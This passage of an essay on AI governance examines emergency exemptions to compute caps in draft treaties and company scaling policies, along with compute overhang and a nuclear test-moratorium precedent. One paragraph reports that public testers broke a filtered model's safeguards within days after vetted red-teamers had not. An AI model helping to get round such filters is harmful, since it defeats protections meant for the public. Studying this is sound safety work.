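The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes a procedure similar to the one for inhalers. It permits research on drug discovery, materials and climate modelling as long as the work does not advance general AI abilities. A biological model as large as ESM3 would exceed the training cap, but the treaty's technical body could authorise medical and other models above the cap and supervise their training. The head of that body would decide which activities were safe, and the United States and China could each veto the decision.

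This test is less strict than the one for inhalers. An activity has to be safe, but nobody has to show that it is necessary or that existing models would not do as well. Drafters could easily add both requirements. The United States and China would probably approve the same vaccine model in a pandemic, but during a crisis over Taiwan each would have reason to veto whatever the other wanted. A frightened government's only lawful option would then be to withdraw from the agreement.

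The draft also lets the head of the technical body alter the training limits at once if delay would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. This provision is presumably meant for lowering the limits, but its wording does not rule out raising them. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was more permissive. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, and would have let a 15-member council approve such changes by a majority of those voting. Ten members made a quorum, so six votes could have kept a higher limit in force against the wishes of the United States or China.

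Miotti's draft contains no exemptions for particular uses. A country that needed one large medical model would have to persuade the others to raise the cap for everyone, or withdraw. This strictness keeps small exceptions from accumulating, but it can turn a narrow request into a dispute about the whole treaty.

### Emergency clauses in company policies

A company that has limited itself can lift those limits without anyone's consent. It can still state in advance which emergencies would lead it to do so, and Anthropic's statements on this have changed over the years. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing training or delaying releases whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It also stated that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own.

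That policy made an exception for an extreme emergency. Anthropic might loosen its limits substantially if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help stop it. Anthropic would consult governments first and explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. A pandemic or a recession would not have qualified.

Later versions loosened the conditions for an exemption. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without comparable protection. That developer could now be an ordinary competitor, and no catastrophe had to be imminent. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would add little to the total risk in that situation. It would have to acknowledge that risk openly and urge the American government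 to regulate.

In 2023 Anthropic committed to restraint except in an emergency, but in February 2026 it dropped the commitment to act alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic aims to follow when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it admits that this has not happened yet.

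Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause even if others did not. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives another argument for the change, which is that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a model dangerous, since doing so could trigger a costly pause. That criticism is fair, but a company can avoid awkward findings under almost any rule it enforces on itself. A company may also do more than its policy requires, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model in November.

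OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided it confirmed the change in risk and announced the adjustment. When one company loosens its limits, clauses like these can allow others to do the same. Suppose five companies have them, and each has a 5 percent chance in any year of loosening its limits for reasons of its own. The chance that at least one does so is 23 percent, and the others may then have grounds to follow. One company's financial trouble could therefore end restraint across the industry, even if the other companies had no need to loosen their limits.

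### Whether an exemption can stay narrow

CFCs inside inhalers cannot cool a refrigerator, so inspectors could check the Montreal Protocol's exemption for inhalers by counting tonnes. A general AI model is much harder to confine to one use, because the same weights can help to design a vaccine, break into a computer network and build the next model. Anyone who copies the weights gets all of those abilities. If a government allows a company to train a larger general model for medical research, that model could also be used for the other purposes.

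The objection is weaker when the model already exists and the exemption covers only its use. The company can keep the weights on its own servers, admit only approved medical teams and record every request. Anthropic already exempts some trusted users from the automatic filters that block dangerous questions about biology and chemistry.

Supervision can fail. Finke describes a test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a filtered model. Nobody succeeded on all ten test questions, but when the developers let the public try, several people did so within five days. A few dozen vetted laboratories have much less reason to attack the filters than people competing to break them, but a laboratory may still employ a spy, and legitimate questions about viruses will look a lot like the dangerous ones.

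Supervision by a company would also do little to reassure a foreign government. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors can check whether someone is creating a new model much more easily than whether someone is using an existing one for dangerous research. For example, slow connections between chips can prevent large training runs while still allowing a model to answer questions, but they don't show inspectors whether those questions are about antibodies or better training methods.

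Capping the computing power available under an exemption would help limit the harm from misuse, as limits on quantity did with CFCs. If vaccine teams could use 2 percent of a company's computing power and someone diverted a quarter of that to AI research, the diversion would amount to only 0.5 percent of the company's total, too little to speed up its research much. The cap would not protect against theft of the model weights, so it would have to come with strong security.

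Specialised models avoid most of these difficulties, because a model trained only on proteins cannot plan a cyberattack and inspectors could verify what went into it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require developers to show inspectors the code and data for medium-sized training runs, and the same condition could apply to medical models above the cap. The hard cases would come when a protein model was not good enough and its developers wanted to add scientific papers, then computer code, then the ability to plan experiments. Each addition could be reasonable, but together they would produce something close to the general model the cap was meant to prevent.

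Expiry dates make it easier to correct a bad exemption, because people who want to keep it must ask again. Permission to use a held-back model could end after 90 days unless the developer showed that the model had contributed something permitted AI could not. A fixed date is safer than waiting for somebody to declare the emergency over, although renewal can become a habit. American presidents have renewed the national emergency declared after 11 September 2001 every year for more than two decades. Expiry dates are much more useful for exemptions that allow access to a model than for those that allow training. A company can close users' accounts on the day the permission ends, but a model trained under an exemption will still exist after the exemption expires.

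## Whether a restart in an emergency could be reversed

A government that lifts a limit on AI for a two-year emergency can reimpose it afterwards, but the models developers trained during those two years will still exist. Thieves may have copied them, and researchers will remember which methods worked. A refusal to restart is easier to reverse, because the government can change its mind a month later. Refusing can also do permanent harm, since people may die in the meantime. But officials can roughly estimate the harm from waiting another month, whereas the risk from a new model continues for as long as the model exists.

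That difference can decide whether a restart is worthwhile. In the earlier pandemic example, saving about 1.5 million lives justified an added extinction risk of about 0.018 percent. Suppose a new model adds a risk of 0.005 percent a year. If the model vanished when the pandemic ended two years later, the total risk would be 0.01 percent, and the restart would be justified. If it remained for twenty years, the total would be 0.1 percent, more than five times the justified risk. The yearly risk might fall as people learned to defend themselves against an ageing model. The model might also help cure other diseases later, but those cures would not count as relief from the emergency.

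### What a government can take back

| What the restart changes | Can a government undo it? |
|---|---|
| Permission to train larger models | Yes, by withdrawing it |
| Use of data centres | Yes, and inspectors can check |
| Access to a model on a company's servers | Yes, though users keep what they made with it |
| Weights on a company's servers | Partly, because nobody can prove that no other copies exist |
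| Weights that anyone can download | No |
| Training methods | No |

Restricting access is fairly easy. In 2026 Anthropic limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Copied weights are much harder to deal with. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters to make theft harder and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A company that rushed to train a model in an emergency would have less time for such work. A thief would still need many chips to run a large model widely, so chip tracking could limit the harm from a stolen copy.

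A compute cap restored after an emergency would restrict developers less than before if training methods had improved in the meantime. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a government suspends a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP for two years while methods improve threefold a year. Developers could then do with 10²⁴ FLOP what used to take 9 × 10²⁴, so the government would have to cut the cap to a ninth of its old level to restrict them as much as before. Some of that progress would have happened under the cap anyway, but the large experiments allowed during the suspension would probably speed it up. If a single consumer graphics chip could eventually train a dangerous model, limits on compute would no longer work.

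The AI Futures Project has tried to design a slowdown that governments could undo. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would pause most software progress but keep building data centres. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists "make progress reversible" as one of the plan's principles. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that if the deal broke down, each could destroy the other's without starting a world war.

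Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that a country breaking the deal could carry off its weights and research findings just before the attack. Its rival might also decide not to attack, because an attack would lead to both countries losing their data centres, while joining the race would let both keep them. Plan A could therefore reverse the growth in hardware if both governments followed through, but it could not reverse the growth in knowledge.

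### How gains accumulate behind a limit

A cap on training runs does not necessarily stop researchers from improving their methods or factories from making more chips. Both add to the compute overhang, which could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities after a halt.

As an illustration, suppose that a cap holds for three years. The computing power available to developers grows 2.5 times a year, and better methods make each unit of it 3 times as productive each year. Effective computing means the amount that the old methods would have needed for the same result. Lifting the cap would allow it to jump by a factor of

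(2.5 × 3)³ ≈ 420.

The jump would be only 7.5-fold after one year and about 56-fold after two. It would be much smaller if the slowdown also limited chip production or research.

| What the slowdown limits | Growth in computing per year | Improvement in methods per year | Possible jump after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs only | 2.5 times | 3 times | 420 times |
| Training runs and chip production | 1.2 times | 3 times | 47 times |
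| Training runs and research | 2.5 times | 1.3 times | 34 times |
| All three | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 4 times |

The rates are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If methods improved 60-fold a year, the highest estimate, the result would be more than three million instead of 420.

A cap on training would not slow research much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined 36 improvements in training methods and found that strict caps on compute would still have allowed about half of them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research directly, so fewer advances would accumulate during a slowdown if states could enforce those restrictions.

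Plan A would deliberately let hardware accumulate, because large models whose reasoning people can read may be safer than small models that use cleverer methods. Forethought calculates that the world's AI compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes self-improvement five times as fast, a burst of progress that would have taken a year with 2030 hardware would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forethought leans towards capping hardware first and letting software advance slowly. A government can easily add chips later, but will be very reluctant to destroy them if it has built too many. The main drawback of this approach is losing the likely safety advantage of larger models. Another is that new software is more likely than new hardware to reach secret projects.

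An overhang also leaves other countries less time to respond to a restart. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a leading country that pauses while compute keeps growing. At the start of the pause, a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch up. Two years later it would need less than six months, because it would have far more compute for the same task. The scenario is hypothetical, but it suggests that an emergency late in a pause is more dangerous than the same emergency early on.

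### Whether the jump would happen

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for precedents for overhang and found none. It found that land speed records came closest, but the effect did not last. A reader replied that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper during a pause. This is a good reason to doubt that other technologies are a guide to AI, provided that companies keep buying chips for other uses.

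AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that the main uncertainty is whether a developer that resumed large training runs would return to its old rate of progress or catch up to where it would otherwise have been. Several things would slow it down. Its engineers would have no experience of runs hundreds of times larger than their last one, and methods that work in small models sometimes fail in large ones. It would also need money and electricity for such a run. A careful company would probably take several smaller steps, but a government in an emergency might press it to take the largest one it could.

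Even a complete catch-up would not necessarily make a slowdown harmful. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that people often don't say whether they think an overhang would make a pause harmful or just less helpful than it looks. In the 420-fold example, developers would make three years of progress very quickly but end up no further ahead than if there had been no cap.

Catching up could be safer in some cases. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models an 18-month advance to AI that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A 12-month pause at the start lowers that chance to about 70 percent, because the developer later passes through each dangerous level more quickly. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the chance, because a more dangerous model is in use during the pause. These results assume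 that the danger of an advance depends on how far it goes, not how fast. That assumption is least plausible in an emergency, when hurried testers could easily miss faults.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Governments have broken a restraint during a crisis before and later agreed on a new one. Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric nuclear tests, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Public fear of radioactive fallout grew, and at the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. In August, President Eisenhower offered to halt American tests for a year if the other two countries did the same. Talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October, after all three had carried out some last-minute tests.

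The negotiators could not agree on inspections inside the Soviet Union, while the Pentagon, the American weapons laboratories and the Soviet military all pressed for new tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin. According to Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface Nuclear Testing Moves Underground* (2023), the Soviet government admitted that fallout was harmful but considered national security more important. The United States followed with underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric ones the next spring. Britain joined in, but Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* found that the British government was very reluctant and that neither its military nor its atomic scientists had lobbied strongly for tests.

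After the moratorium collapsed, the two superpowers exploded more than 200 weapons by the end of 1962, or about 150 a year. Before the moratorium, the three countries together had averaged fewer than 40 atmospheric tests a year. The later count includes underground tests, but testing clearly increased a great deal. The Soviet Union also exploded the largest bomb ever tested, with a yield of about 50 megatons.

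No treaty could remove the fallout from these tests or the knowledge gained from them. In a March 1962 speech, Kennedy said that the Soviet series had not given Moscow nuclear superiority but had given Soviet laboratories a mass of data to work on for two or three years (Kennedy, 1962, *1962 Presidential Speech President Kennedy on Disarmament and Testing*). He used this gain in data to justify new American tests in the atmosphere.

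The new tests also increased public alarm about fallout, which helped force negotiations, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments more interested in an agreement. On 5 August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Unlike the moratorium, it was legally binding, and none of the three has tested in the atmosphere since. But it allowed underground tests, which became routine, and France and China ignored it for years.

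Kennedy had also lost faith in informal promises. According to The Harvard Crimson's *The President's Speech*, he argued that scientists could not be expected to keep preparing tests that might never happen. When he postponed some underground tests in January 1963, he ruled out another indefinite moratorium and kept the country ready to resume testing at any time (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*).

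*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* lists the 1958 nuclear test moratorium among restraints that may never end, because the 1963 treaty made it law. That reasonably describes where the superpowers' atmospheric testing stands today, but it leaves out the hundreds of explosions between the moratorium and the treaty. If an AI restart went equally far beyond the old limit, a later treaty might come too late.

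### Do emergency measures outlast emergencies?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments often keep some of the power they gain in an emergency. The American government taxed, spent and regulated more during the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. It gave up much of this power after each crisis but never returned to its earlier level, as Econlib summarises. Higgs calls this a ratchet effect. New agencies and larger budgets survive, and people get used to a government that does more, according to the F. A. Hayek Program. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, Higgs adds that opportunists inside and outside the government play a part at every stage.

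*Crises and government* (2018) found some support for this in other countries. Governments tended to be larger five years after a currency crisis, and larger still after ten, though other events in those ten years may explain some of the growth.

Higgs himself discusses a counterexample, the depression of the 1890s. It was a severe national emergency, but the federal government expanded little in response because the dominant ideology opposed intervention, as Lanke (2014) also stresses in an account of the book. Governments also sometimes give up emergency powers completely. In the Second World War, the United States stopped the production of civilian cars and rationed petrol, which annoyed nearly everyone, and it ended both measures soon after the fighting stopped. But employers still withhold income tax from wages, as they have since 1943, which gives the government a steady income.

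Higgs wrote about governments gaining power, but his explanation also applies to an AI restart, which would mostly free companies from a rule. A temporary measure is harder to end once organisations depend on it. By the end of a two-year emergency, a restarted industry would have new data centres, investors and customers, and probably military contracts. Nuclear testing had no comparable customers, so campaigners against it faced much less commercial opposition. A slowdown can also create defenders, such as an agency that enforces the limit, and they would press to restore it.

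If a restart allows new training, the ratchet is therefore more likely than a repeat of 1963. The main exception would be an accident that frightened governments but left them able to act. Access to a finished model for a fixed period is more like petrol rationing, since it creates few new vested interests and no new models. A government that wants to be able to reverse a restart should therefore try existing models before it allows new training.
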